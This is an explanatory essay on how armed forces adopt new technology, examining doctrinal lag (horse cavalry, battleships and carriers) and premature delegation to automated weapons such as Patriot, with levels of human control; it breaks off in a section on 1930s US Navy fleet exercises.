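# Doctrinal Lag and Premature Delegation: How Armed Forces Adopt New Technology, and What It Means for AI

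## What do "doctrinal lag" and "premature delegation" mean?

An armed force can make two opposite mistakes with a new technology. In doctrinal lag, it keeps fighting in the old way after a better one is available. In premature delegation, it hands a decision to a machine before the machine is reliable and before its crew can correct it.

The US Army's horse cavalry is a standard example of lag. On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, ten of the Army's fifteen cavalry regiments still rode horses, three combined horses with vehicles, and only two were fully mechanized, according to Nafziger's *U.S. Army Combat Units 1 September 1939* (1996).

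In the standard example of premature delegation, an American battery of Patriot missiles, a highly automated air defence system, shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer had classified the descending aircraft as an Iraqi missile, and the battery's crew, who had learned in training to trust the system, had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

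Both terms are accusations, and historians dispute some of the best-known cases, so each term needs a clear definition and a standard of evidence.

### Doctrine and equipment

Doctrine is the agreed way a force intends to fight, as set out in its manuals and taught in its schools. *Technology and Military Doctrine* (Holley, 2004), a collection of essays by a historian and retired US Air Force major general, defines it as "what is officially approved to be taught" about how to carry out a military task. Doctrine covers how to put a strategy into practice, and it guides commanders without binding them. Because everyone has learned the same methods, a unit that loses contact with headquarters can still act in a way that fits the larger operation.

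Holley's account of how doctrine forms explains why it trails equipment. His example is air combat in the First World War, when pilots found it very hard to hit a fast target from a moving aircraft. A pilot might reason that attacking from directly behind would help, since the enemy would be less likely to see him and would not drift across his sights. Holley calls this idea a concept. It becomes doctrine only after other pilots try it, kills go up, instructors start teaching it, and it eventually enters the manuals. Holley wants armed forces to go through these steps deliberately. He proposes that staff collect records of combat, exercises and tests, draft a general rule from them while looking hard for cases that contradict it, and then publish and teach the rule. He thought the search for contrary cases was probably among the least developed parts of the process as the armed forces practised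 it.

A regiment can receive a new weapon in a single delivery, but experience with it builds up slowly, and an army can use that experience only if somebody writes it down. The American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan, whom Holley quotes, blamed the delay on people. He wrote that one or two energetic men can improve a weapon, while new tactics have to overcome "the inertia of a conservative class". Holley finds this explanation too easy and mostly blames armies' poor procedures for turning experience into rules, which an army can fix. Trials of a new device often mislead, for instance, because the device breaks down and the troops conclude that the whole idea is bad. Rank also distorts the record. At one fleet exercise attended by King George V, the gunners shot so badly at a radio-controlled target aircraft that its controller deliberately crashed it into the sea, to spare the king the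 sight of it flying through the fleet unharmed.

A force can own a new weapon and still fight in the old way. A British division had 24 machine guns in 1899 and still had 24 in 1914, although British observers of the Russo-Japanese War had reported the slaughter such guns caused. By the end of 1918 it had more than 500. The gun had improved only in detail, and Holley infers from Britain's spending on other weapons that policy rather than a lack of money had kept the number down. In May 1940 the French and British armies in France had more tanks than the Germans, many of them excellent. But French doctrine called for advances in fixed phases within rigid boundaries, an updated version of the methods of 1918. German doctrine encouraged commanders to exploit any gap they found.

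### Who decides to fire

Premature delegation, by contrast, concerns which decisions a force leaves to a machine. The most useful vocabulary comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which treats control as a continuum from manual operation to full autonomy. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years.

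| Level of control | What people do | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Carry out most or all of the task themselves | The weapon does not fire |
| In the loop | Keep key functions and make most or all decisions, including the decision to fire | The weapon does not fire |
| On the loop (supervisory control) | Set goals, watch the system and step in when necessary | The weapon fires |
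| Full autonomy | Neither guide the system nor have any means of stepping in | The weapon fires |

Patriot's two modes illustrate the table's distinction between an operator in the loop and one on the loop. In semi-automatic mode, the operator is in the loop because the system will not fire without authorisation. In automatic mode, the operator is on the loop because the system fires unless someone stops it. If a distracted or confused crew fails to act, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but may launch a mistaken attack in automatic mode. Hawley calls supervisory control "near-autonomous" when people monitor the system only loosely but can still overrule an attack.

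The US Department of Defense draws the lines a little differently in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which distinguishes semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly matches the first two to "in the loop" and "on the loop". The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action. Hawley's "autonomy" is narrower, because it also requires that people have no way to intervene. An operator may therefore still be able to stop a weapon that is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense.

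Human control can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Hawley concludes from Patriot that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated, because the crew can stop the missile but does not know when to do so.

### Adopting a weapon and delegating a decision

A force can buy a technology quickly and still be slow to let it make decisions. The US Army fielded the Patriot system in January 1984 with an automatic mode installed, but instructed crews not to use it. Studies in which Hawley took part had found the firing software "brittle", meaning that it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. Crews first used automatic mode in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step.

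The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is a more recent case. It can find and track targets by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack or abort. As Just Security points out, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on both its abilities and the choice to let it use them. A force can reverse that choice with an order, which is much easier than replacing a fleet of drones.

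A force can be guilty of both doctrinal lag and premature delegation with the same weapon, so the two mistakes are not quite opposite ends of a scale from timid to reckless. By Hawley's account, the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode without accepting that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one, and it did not prepare its crews for that job. The Army delegated the decision early, and its doctrine for supervising the machine came only later. Refusing to delegate can also be a kind of lag. Hawley argues that operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and that a high level of automation is clearly necessary there.

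### The test for each mistake

A charge of doctrinal lag needs all of the following to be true:

- Somebody had demonstrated a better method, in war or in realistic trials. A prediction that later came true is not enough.
- The force could afford it, counting ammunition, training and supply as well as the purchase price.
- The force knew about it.
- The force did not take it up.
- The failure had a cost, in lives, battles or time.

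Whether a decision counts as lag depends heavily on when it was made, as one of Holley's longer cases shows. Between 1842 and 1845 the US Army's Ordnance Department, which chose the Army's weapons, tested rifles that loaded at the breech rather than the muzzle, and the results were very discouraging. Its decision to stay with muzzle-loaders was not lag then, because nobody had demonstrated a better weapon. But by the eve of the Civil War, Secretary of War John Floyd judged breech-loaders by far the most efficient arms ever issued and wanted all light troops to have them. The Department instead kept looking for the best model, and in February 1861 its head still called the muzzle-loader "unsurpassed for military purposes". He dismissed repeating rifles partly because soldiers in the front rank would fear the men behind them, and he does not seem to have considered that such rifles might do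 away with close ranks. In 1864 a new chief of ordnance reported that repeaters were the troops' favourite weapon.

That looks like a strong case, though the condition most open to argument is cost. Ordnance officials wanted a single standard weapon because it simplified training and ammunition supply, which is a serious reason in a war. Holley and the historians he follows reply that the North had the industry to mass-produce better rifles, and that it ended the war with more than a million obsolete muskets it had never issued.

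A charge of premature delegation has two parts, and it needs both. The first is that the force handed over a decision without proof that the machine was reliable in the real conditions of use. Those conditions matter most, as Patriot illustrates. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States briefly deployed in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley considers that level of automation entirely appropriate for Safeguard. But Patriot worked in the lower sky, which is crowded with friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks, so a good design for Safeguard was no evidence of safety there.

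The second part is that people could not correct the machine's mistakes, even if they could stop it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automated air defence systems, sets three conditions for real control besides the power to abort. Operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's output instead of simply trusting it.

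A force can delegate a decision that comes before the final one. The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves, but the computer had already classified the object in the sky, which was the decision that mattered.

### Hindsight and selection

Two biases make both charges easier to bring than they should be. The first is hindsight bias. Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Hawley's example is the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, which destroyed a US Navy F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge of the engagement, on the ground that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this obvious hindsight bias, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. The board may well have been right that the evidence was there, but blame depends on whether someone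 in that position, with that training, could have picked it out in time.

The same problem affects older history. Holley concedes that hindsight makes the cavalry's failures so clear to later readers. The best protection is to rely on what people wrote before the outcome. A 1992 working paper by Hawley warned about the risks of automated air defence, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This is much better evidence than a warning remembered afterwards, though the story comes from Hawley himself and the published version dates from 2005, after the shootdowns. Armies also receive plenty of warnings that come to nothing, and nobody quotes those. Hawley says that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will happen but poor at predicting when or how often.

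The second problem is selection bias. Historians and inquiries study disasters and pay little attention to cases where caution or haste was justified. For example, the British army largely ignored the elaborate doctrine that William Congreve published in 1814 for his war rockets, and within a few decades ordinary artillery was far better than the rocket. Few people cite this example of good judgement.

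Scholarship on military innovation also tends to favour change. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, gives two examples. Adam Grissom found in a 2006 review of the field that scholars studied only reforms that had made forces more effective. Stephen Rosen reported in an influential 1991 book that an extensive search had found no clear case of a bad innovation in the US military.

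Kuo argues in *Dangerous Changes* that innovation can also weaken a force, most often when its commitments outgrow its resources and it cuts old capabilities to fund unproven new ones. His main case is British armour. Between the world wars, Britain built brigades almost entirely of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from other arms. They did badly in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. Britain changed in time but chose the wrong change, so this was neither doctrinal lag nor premature delegation. Anyone urging a force to hurry has to consider the risk that it will change in the wrong way.

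Studies of automated weapons, by contrast, tend to focus on failures. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 such systems and examined four in detail, all of which had shot down aircraft by mistake. This is a sensible way to learn how human control breaks down, but it cannot show how often it does. Estimating that also requires counting the engagements that went well, and such counts are rare. Hawley gives one for Patriot in 2003, when two of 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That share is alarming, but it comes from very few firings in a single campaign.

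## Did armies keep horse cavalry too long?

Horse cavalry is the most commonly cited example of doctrinal lag. Historians have disputed almost every part of the popular story, in which machine guns made horsemen useless by 1914 and vain officers kept them anyway until German tanks destroyed them in 1939. The charge that armies kept cavalry too long fits Britain and the United States much better in the late 1930s than in the 1920s, and it hardly fits Poland, the Soviet Union or Germany.

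Part of the dispute comes from the word "cavalry", which covered two kinds of work. Tedesco (1995), in *"Greasy Automatons" and "The Horsey Set"*, a thesis on the US cavalry between the world wars, separates fighting in the main battle, above all the massed charge, from work around it, such as scouting, guarding the army against surprise, pursuing a beaten enemy and raiding. Rifles had made the massed charge very dangerous by the 1860s. The other jobs depended on moving quickly across country, so an army could have good reason to keep horses for them until vehicles could do the same.

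### The accusation

Two British soldiers made famous the accusation that armies kept horse cavalry too long. Colonel J. F. C. Fuller was the British Army's leading advocate of tanks after 1918, and Basil Liddell Hart was a captain who became a military writer. According to Searle (2023), in *Reactionaries or Realists?*, a study of British cavalry between the wars, both blamed a "cavalry mentality" for disrupting the Army's move to armoured vehicles. Liddell Hart wrote in 1925 that cavalry enthusiasts, "reluctant to see their old love disappear", exaggerated what little value horses still had.

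Neither man was neutral. The Army was shrinking, and tank units and cavalry regiments were competing for the same men and money. Fuller also distorted the evidence when he wrote in 1920 that swords and lances had played practically no part in the Boer War of 1899 to 1902. A British cavalry division had charged successfully at Klip Drift in February 1900.

The American scholar Edward Katzenbach turned the quarrel into a general theory in a 1958 article in the journal *Public Policy*. He asked why armies kept horse cavalry for decades after the appearance of weapons that should have ended it. He argued that military reform slows down in peacetime, and that defending the cavalry was bound up with "the emotion-packed matter of prestige", so officers who argued for the horse were also defending their own standing. Tedesco reports his remark that American cavalrymen, who preferred to charge with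 pistols, were mounting the inaccurate on the unstable. Later writers took the cavalry as a model of how armed forces in general react to new technology.

Katzenbach suggests a believable motive for clinging to an obsolete weapon, but the motive doesn't show that cavalry was obsolete, since officers with selfish reasons for an opinion are sometimes right. His critics have mostly focused on his failure to show that it was.

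### The case for the horsemen

Searle disagrees with these critics but lays out their case. Gervase Phillips argues that European cavalry reformed itself considerably before 1914, and that keeping horsemen after 1918 did not show hostility to technology. Stephen Badsey views British cavalry's achievements on the Western Front favourably. Robert Larson found reactionary officers in the British Army but denies that they held up mechanization, the replacement of horses by armoured vehicles. He points out that cavalrymen were losing senior posts and that the Army was steadily reducing the cavalry's role in its manuals. David French attributes the delay to lack of money.

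From 1904 the British gave their cavalry the same magazine rifle as the infantry, and by 1914 British cavalry could take and hold ground on foot. British, Canadian and Indian horsemen made at least 20 successful charges on the Western Front between 1915 and 1918, each with at most a few hundred riders and with machine guns and artillery firing in support. Cavalry also did well in the open country of Palestine in 1917 and 1918, and both sides used it on a large scale in the Soviet-Polish War of 1919 to 1920.

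Horses still had some use by 1914, but a successful charge does not show whether the same men and fodder could have done more elsewhere. Late in the war, cavalry made up only about two per cent of the British and French armies in the west, and many British generals still thought that was too much. General Sir John Monash, who commanded the Australians there, complained about crowding roads, billets and watering places with a large mounted force on the bare chance that it might be useful. Horses also died in large numbers. The British used more than 518,000 in the Boer War, and about two thirds of them died.

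The revisionists have a stronger case for the 1920s. The tanks of 1918 were slow, broke down often and were hard to control in action, so they could not scout. Faster machines appeared later, but they were expensive. In the 1930s the US Army estimated that one armoured car cost as much as ten four-man horse patrols, and one tank as much as a hundred.

### Britain: keeping the regiments

Searle re-examined the War Office's papers and also faulted the cavalry, but for a different reason than Fuller did. In his account, cavalry officers could accept machines but not the abolition of their regiments and the loss of a way of life built around polo, hunting and service in India.

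Defenders of horse cavalry usually agreed that the horse would disappear one day but said that the day had not yet come. Major-General W. D. Bird made this argument against Fuller in 1920. Lieutenant-General Sir David Campbell made it in 1926, saying that the point was clear to anyone less bigoted than a "tank maniac", and General Sir George Barrow made it in 1929. The argument was fair in 1920, but an officer could repeat it every year without saying what would change his mind.

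In 1926 the War Office set up a Cavalry Committee to look for savings. It sent a questionnaire to 52 officers, 33 of them from its two lists of cavalrymen. They were to assume that a war on the European continent was extremely improbable and that any expedition would probably go to an undeveloped country. The questionnaire also ruled out tanks as part of a cavalry formation. These assumptions were bound to favour the horse. On the main question, 17 officers wanted to keep the existing strength, six would have replaced three regiments with armoured-car or machine-gun units, and four thought the cavalry division unnecessary. The committee's final report called it "essential" that cavalrymen keep a blade, though each man would now carry either a sword or a lance, not both. It also proposed recruiting lighter men to spare the horses.

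Some of those assumptions were sensible. Searle himself accepts that the Army's next war seemed most likely to be fought outside western Europe, and that replacing the cavalry would take years. In 1927 General Sir George Milne, then head of the Army, and three colleagues argued that cutting cavalry would save little, because the Army would have to spend the money on armoured vehicles that did not yet exist. The government converted two regiments to armoured cars that year.

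The more damaging decisions came later. The committee's chairman, General Sir Archibald Montgomery-Massingberd, became head of the Army in 1933. In October 1934 he proposed a Mobile Division that would combine a tank brigade with a mechanized cavalry brigade. This saved the cavalry regiments, but they needed vehicles, and light tanks were cheap. In November 1936 the War Office decided that every mechanized cavalry unit should become a light tank regiment. Meanwhile the Army gradually abandoned its project for the medium tank that its own armour experts had wanted.

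Much of the old thinking survived in the Army's instructions for these units. One training pamphlet said the Mobile Division would serve an expeditionary force "in the same way as the old Cavalry Division", and Searle considers its list of tasks essentially the same as in 1914. A pamphlet of January 1939 described a regiment with 28 tanks, all armed only with machine guns. Against heavier tanks, it could only try to lure them towards another unit's anti-tank guns. In May 1939 the Director of Military Training asked for a horse for every officer in the tank regiments and the mechanized cavalry, partly because cavalry officers would be hard to recruit without them. That proposal failed, but in August the Army agreed to guarantee the cavalry's existing allowance of horses for another three years.

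Searle's evidence about attitudes is very good, but his evidence about their consequences is weaker. A government sub-committee found in late 1936 that shortage of money had held back tank experiments since 1927, and that international disarmament talks had hindered work on a medium tank. In 1937 the Treasury was still delaying orders. Searle concedes that it is "tricky" to blame the cavalry for the loss of the medium tank. His best support comes from J. P. Harris, a historian who generally defends Montgomery-Massingberd but thinks the plans for the Mobile Division were "unduly influenced by a desire to find congenial employment for cavalry regiments".

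Kuo blames tank enthusiasts for the British Army's lack of a balanced force of tanks, infantry and guns, because they built brigades of almost nothing but tanks. Cavalrymen could also have pulled the Army away from a balanced force, so the two explanations are compatible. But if Kuo is right, abolishing the cavalry, as some tank advocates wished, would not have been enough to produce one.

The tests for lag give different results at different dates. The accusation that Britain kept its cavalry too long fails before 1927, when the Army demonstrated the better method with an experimental force of tanks, armoured cars, motorized infantry and artillery. For the next few years, the Army probably could not have afforded to convert. From 1934 the accusation holds in a narrower form. The force Britain sent to France in 1939 had no horsed cavalry, so the Army had not kept its horses too long for the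 war that mattered most. But it had kept the cavalry regiments and their idea of their job, and it bought tanks to suit them. The Mobile Division, by then the 1st Armoured Division, was not ready when Germany attacked in May 1940, although lack of money was also partly to blame.

### The United States: men, not money

American cavalrymen learned little from the First World War because they hardly fought in it on horseback. One improvised squadron fought in September and October 1918, until exhaustion and poor horses took it out of action. Two boards of officers then reviewed the war's lessons, and both endorsed the existing cavalry doctrine. As Tedesco explains, the Army's leaders regarded trench warfare as an aberration.

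Congress then made change harder. The National Defense Act of 1920 abolished the separate Tank Corps and gave tanks to the infantry. It also gave each branch a chief, a major general who was responsible for its units' equipment, personnel and training but did not command them. The law barred the cavalry from owning tanks, so the cavalry called the tanks it began buying in the 1930s "combat cars".

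The Army tried an experimental mechanized force in 1928, but its vehicles dated from the First World War and broke down within three months. It formed another in 1930. *The U.S. Army's Mechanized Cavalry Doctrine in World War II* (DiMarco, 1995) describes how the new Chief of Staff, General Douglas MacArthur, dissolved that force in 1931 and told each branch to mechanize for its own purposes. But MacArthur also said that the horse was no more mobile than it had been a thousand years before, and that the cavalry must replace or supplement it, or disappear.

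The cavalry therefore had the Chief of Staff's backing early on, but it mechanized slowly. Its first mechanized regiment trained at Fort Knox, Kentucky, in 1933, and a second joined it only in 1938. Some of the resistance came from outside the cavalry. When officers at Fort Knox asked for the 4th Cavalry, stationed in South Dakota, the local congressman blocked the move. Tedesco thinks that most cavalry officers were neither diehards nor zealots, and that they understood the horse was losing its value. He blames the successive chiefs of cavalry, who avoided a choice that would split their officers and so "sacrificed the cavalry's future on the altar of branch unity". One of them, Major General Leon Kromer, still wrote in 1938 that the cavalry's failures in the First World War had come from "nonconformity to American doctrine".

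Major General John Herr, who succeeded Kromer in March 1938, is usually blamed for keeping horse cavalry too long. *In Defense of the Horse* (Seals, 2009), an openly sympathetic essay on a horsemanship website, argues that he deserves better. Herr told Congress in February 1939 that "the iron horse is here to stay". He wanted a corps of horse and mechanized divisions working together. After Germany invaded Poland, he called for the Army's one mechanized cavalry brigade to grow into a division, with more such divisions to follow. He also promoted regiments that carried some of their horses on trucks, so they could cover long distances by road and then ride across country.

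Seals is right that Herr did not simply oppose machines. But Herr wanted new units in addition to the horse regiments, and would not convert the regiments he had. In October 1939 he wrote to General George Marshall, the new Chief of Staff, that the Army had one mechanized brigade while Germany had at least ten armoured divisions. He also said in the letter that the men for any expansion should not come from existing units. Major Robert Grow, who worked in Herr's office, recalled him saying that the War Department would take away a single horse soldier only over his dead body.

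By then the evidence for machines was strong. In manoeuvres near Plattsburg, New York, in August 1939, the organizers had to halt the mechanized brigade because it was about to overrun the other side's rear and end the exercise early. In Louisiana the following May, the Army combined the cavalry's brigade with the infantry's tanks to form its first improvised armoured division, which broke through a prepared position. On the last day, several senior officers met without inviting Herr or the chief of infantry and agreed to take tanks away from both branches. In July 1940 Marshall created a separate Armored Force, which took over the cavalry's mechanized brigade.

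Horse cavalry still sometimes performed well. In the Louisiana manoeuvres of September 1941, as Seals recounts, the 1st Cavalry Division rode 44 miles in 20 hours undetected, crossed a swollen river and caused near panic in an armoured division. But in the Carolinas that November, the Army rearranged two of Herr's mixed regiments so that one had only horses and the other only vehicles. Herr protested, but the regiment with vehicles performed far better.

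By these tests, the American horse cavalry was not lagging for most of the period. The Army could not have afforded to mechanize it before the late 1930s, and the 1928 trial had shown very little. The cavalry did lag between 1938 and 1940. Herr knew what machines could do, and a shortage of money does not excuse his refusal, because it concerned men he already had. The harm was modest, however, because Marshall overruled him 17 months before the United States entered the war.

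### A new doctrine that was also wrong

After the Armored Force left, the Army made a worse mistake with the remaining cavalry by turning it into a specialized scouting force. According to DiMarco, planners expected horse cavalry to do the fighting, so they equipped the mechanized units to scout, mainly with armoured cars and a few light tanks. The Army then retired its horse cavalry without giving mechanized cavalry the fighting role in its doctrine.

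Combat in North Africa in 1942 and 1943 showed that scouts often had to fight to get information. The Army reorganized the units in 1943 and gave them somewhat more firepower, but the instructions it published that September still told them to slip through gaps in the enemy's line and to fight only as far as the task required. According to Prigge (2011), in *Exploiting Combat Experience*, this assumed that scouts would find the kind of wide gaps and open flanks that fast armies had left in the early campaigns in Poland, France, Libya and the Soviet Union. Normandy in 1944 had few of them. When the 113th Cavalry Group, a force of two squadrons, went to guard the flank of an American attack that July, its commander, Colonel William Biddle, found that he was in an infantry battle from the start.

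After the war the Army put Biddle in charge of studying what such groups had done. He sorted the records of 2,837 days of combat by the unit's assigned mission. Defence took up 33 per cent of the days, special tasks such as serving as a reserve or guarding rear areas 29 per cent, protecting other units 25 per cent, and attack 10 per cent. Reconnaissance, the job the units existed for, took up only 3 per cent. The units fought on foot on nearly twice as many days as they fought from vehicles, and they had too few riflemen for fighting on foot. The final report called their official mission "unsound".

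The 3 per cent figure exaggerates the problem. Prigge notes that Biddle counted only scouting by stealth, and that units often scouted while doing something else. Biddle was also judging a doctrine he had suffered under, and few division commanders answered his questionnaire. But of the 67 commanders who answered the question, 62 agreed that combat should be the cavalry's main mission.

This episode meets the tests for lag better than Herr's effort to keep horses does. By mid-1943 the Army had its own evidence from Tunisia that the doctrine was wrong, and a manual is easy to correct. It published much the same instructions anyway, and men went into Normandy trained and equipped for a different kind of fighting. The units adapted, and DiMarco calls their combat record impressive, which limits the damage we can blame on the manual.

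### What horsemen did in the Second World War

On 1 September 1939, near the village of Krojanty, Polish lancers charged German infantry, and German armoured cars then drove them off with gunfire. German propaganda turned this into a false story of lancers attacking tanks, which became the best-known story about cavalry in the war. Poland's 11 horsed cavalry brigades had anti-tank guns, and they normally rode to battle and fought on foot. On the same day as the Krojanty charge, one of these brigades held up a German armoured division for hours at Mokra. The Polish Army wanted to mechanize much more of its cavalry but had neither the money nor the factories, so its continued use of horses was not a case of doctrinal lag.

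The Soviet Union kept horsemen on a far larger scale. Since the 1920s its army had planned to send fast forces, including groups that combined cavalry with tanks, through a gap in the enemy's front and deep into the rear. It dropped the mixed groups in 1939 and brought them back in November 1941, when it was desperately short of tanks. At the peak in 1942 it had almost 100 cavalry divisions, which it mechanized or disbanded as vehicles became available. The last mixed group fought in Manchuria in August 1945. The Soviet Union also built tanks in huge numbers, so it seems to have kept cavalry because vehicles were scarce and often struggled in the terrain, not because it refused to modernize. Herr had argued for a similar mixture, but he wanted it as a permanent design, while the Soviet army used it largely to fill a shortage.

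Small mounted forces also fought elsewhere. An Italian regiment successfully charged Soviet infantry at Izbushensky in August 1942. The only American unit to fight on horseback was the 26th Cavalry, a regiment of about 800 Filipino soldiers with American officers. It helped delay the Japanese advance on Luzon, the main island of the Philippines, while the rest of the army withdrew to the Bataan peninsula. In January 1942 some of its troopers made the US Army's last mounted charge, at the village of Morong. When food on Bataan ran out, the garrison ate the horses.

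Despite its reputation for tank warfare, Germany used more horses in the Second World War than in the First. It employed about 2.75 million horses and mules between 1939 and 1945, including more than 600,000 in the June 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union. Few of them carried cavalrymen, and most pulled guns and supply wagons for the infantry divisions, which made up most of the German army and marched on foot behind a small number of armoured divisions. German commanders knew trucks were better, but Germany could not build enough of them or find the fuel to run them.

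## Did navies neglect the aircraft carrier for the battleship?

Popular histories often cite the battleship, like the cavalry horse, as a weapon that armed forces kept too long. In the usual story, admirals who loved big guns ignored the aircraft carrier until Japanese air attacks proved them wrong. On 7 December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers sank or damaged eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Three days later, land-based Japanese aircraft sank the British battleship Prince of Wales and the battlecruiser Repulse off Malaya.

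American Heritage's *Early Warning* (2026) blames the "battleship admirals, a comfortable majority" for dismissing a successful mock air raid on Hawaii in 1932, and says that the US Navy began 12 battleships and only one carrier between 1936 and 1940. The Navy actually began eight battleships and two carriers in those years, and in 1940 it ordered eleven more large carriers.

The US Navy took carriers seriously from the early 1920s, and most of its doubts about them were sound at the time. Britain deserves more criticism, although its main problems were its naval aircraft and who controlled them. Japan massed its carriers before the other two navies did, and then ran short of trained pilots.

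### What aircraft could do to a battleship

In July 1921 Army bombers under Brigadier General Billy Mitchell, the best-known American advocate of air power, sank the Ostfriesland, a former German battleship, off the coast of Virginia. The ship lay at anchor with no crew to shoot back or pump out water. The bombers flew from land, had two days to sink it, and did so with 2,000-pound bombs. The US Navy did not yet have a carrier, and no carrier aircraft of the 1920s could have delivered such an attack far out at sea. Admiral William Sims, then head of the Naval War College, nevertheless wrote the following March that "the battleship is dead", according to *Carrier Evolution V*.

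A battleship under way was a much harder target, because it could turn while the bombs were falling and its guns could fire at the aircraft. By 1930 naval officers were planning to attack one anyway. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Some Aspects of Carrier and Cruiser Design* (1930) put an air offensive against the enemy's main fleet first among a carrier's tasks, and noted that aircraft big enough for heavy bombs and torpedoes would need the largest carriers. Accuracy was still poor for attacking a moving ship only about 100 feet wide. In the 1932 exercise off Hawaii, 15 bombers aimed 45 bombs of 500 pounds each at a stationary Army ammunition depot from 7,000 feet, and their commander credited 16 with landing within 300 feet.

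American doctrine reflected these limits. Trent Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, explains that officers expected enemy battleships to use gunfire and manoeuvre to defeat an attack by aircraft alone. They thought aircraft would be far more effective while American battleships were also shelling the enemy. The Navy therefore practised combined attacks by aircraft, destroyers and big guns, and relied on them in its plans for a decisive battle.

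Weather and darkness also limited carriers. In the Office of the Chief of the Air Corps' *Fleet Problem XX* (1939), an Army Air Corps officer who had spent months with the fleet reported that fog and storms usually stopped flying altogether and that heavy seas could slow take-offs and landings by 20 to 50 per cent. Night flying required lights on the carrier, which gave away its position. Carriers also had to steam into the wind to launch and recover aircraft, and after a busy day he had seen them about 50 miles from the rest of the fleet, beyond the protection of its guns. The Army Air Corps competed with the Navy for money, so its officer had some reason to stress the carriers' weaknesses. But he doubted anti-aircraft guns just as much, reporting that he had often seen bombers complete their attacks before any gun opened fire.

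By 1940 carrier aircraft had improved greatly, but the evidence from the war was mixed. In November 1940, 21 British biplanes from a single carrier attacked the Italian harbour of Taranto at night and disabled three of Italy's six battleships. In May 1941 a torpedo from another British biplane jammed the rudder of the German battleship Bismarck, which allowed British battleships to catch and destroy her. But in June 1940 two German battleships had found the British carrier Glorious off Norway with none of her aircraft in the air, and sank her with gunfire. Aircraft alone did not sink a battleship that was moving and fighting back until three days after Pearl Harbor, when the Prince of Wales was lost.

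### The mock raids on Panama and Hawaii

The case against the US admirals rests mostly on two exercises. Between 1923 and 1940 the Navy regularly held large manoeuvres called Fleet Problems, in which two opposing fleets operated largely as their commanders chose and umpires ruled on the damage. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) examines all of them.

Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, was the first to include the Navy's two big carriers, the Saratoga and the Lexington. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how a "Black" force had to disable the Panama Canal and a "Blue" force had to protect it, with one big carrier on each side. Admiral William Pratt, commanding Black, wanted to take his striking force on an indirect route past the Galápagos Islands, but the Navy could not afford the fuel for all his destroyers. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves suggested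 sending the Saratoga with a single cruiser instead. On 26 January, shortly before six in the morning, the Saratoga began launching 70 aircraft from about 140 miles off the canal. They reached two sets of locks at about seven, took the defenders completely by surprise, and lost no aircraft to them. The umpires declared the canal inoperable.

Battleships also caught both carriers. A day earlier, the Lexington had sent a strike to the wrong place because of a false report, while Black's battleships were only 15 miles away in a squall. They emerged and opened fire. The umpires should have ruled her sunk, but they called her badly damaged so that she could stay in the exercise. Blue battleships found the Saratoga in fog soon after she launched her aircraft and "sank" her, and a submarine later "sank" her again.

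Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, gave half of his report to aviation and worried that commanders had put the carriers in great danger. Pratt considered the canal worth the loss of a carrier. In *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, an article on how the US Navy learned to use carriers, Jones (2026) finds the official reports too cautious because they focused on operational faults instead of strategic potential. But the faults were real, and the Navy acted on the potential. In the next Fleet Problem, in 1930, it treated carriers as a complete tactical unit that would work with cruisers and destroyers as a fast striking force, according to a history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. Pratt became head of the Navy that September.

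The Hawaiian raid is the more famous of the two, and writers often get it wrong. Jones places it in Fleet Problem XIII and credits the Lexington. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum distinguishes that Fleet Problem, held in March and April 1932, from an earlier joint exercise with the Army. The U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), the carrier commander's own report, shows that the raid belonged to the joint exercise and that both carriers took part. The Blue force's task was to recapture Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, from an imaginary enemy. At daybreak on Sunday 7 February, 150 aircraft took off in rough seas about 40 miles from the island. They attacked airfields, anti-aircraft guns and Army depots, and all returned.

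American Heritage lists ships in the anchorage among the targets, but the report on that first raid mentions none. The commander wanted to weaken the island's air force before the landing, so the exercise did not test whether aircraft could destroy a fleet in harbour. Some of the aircraft his pilots attacked on the ground were decoys. Because of the strong wind, the carriers had to slow to between six and ten knots to launch and recover aircraft. A submarine got within 2,500 yards of the Saratoga, and an umpire assessed 19 per cent damage. The report called the carriers "notably vulnerable" at such moments.

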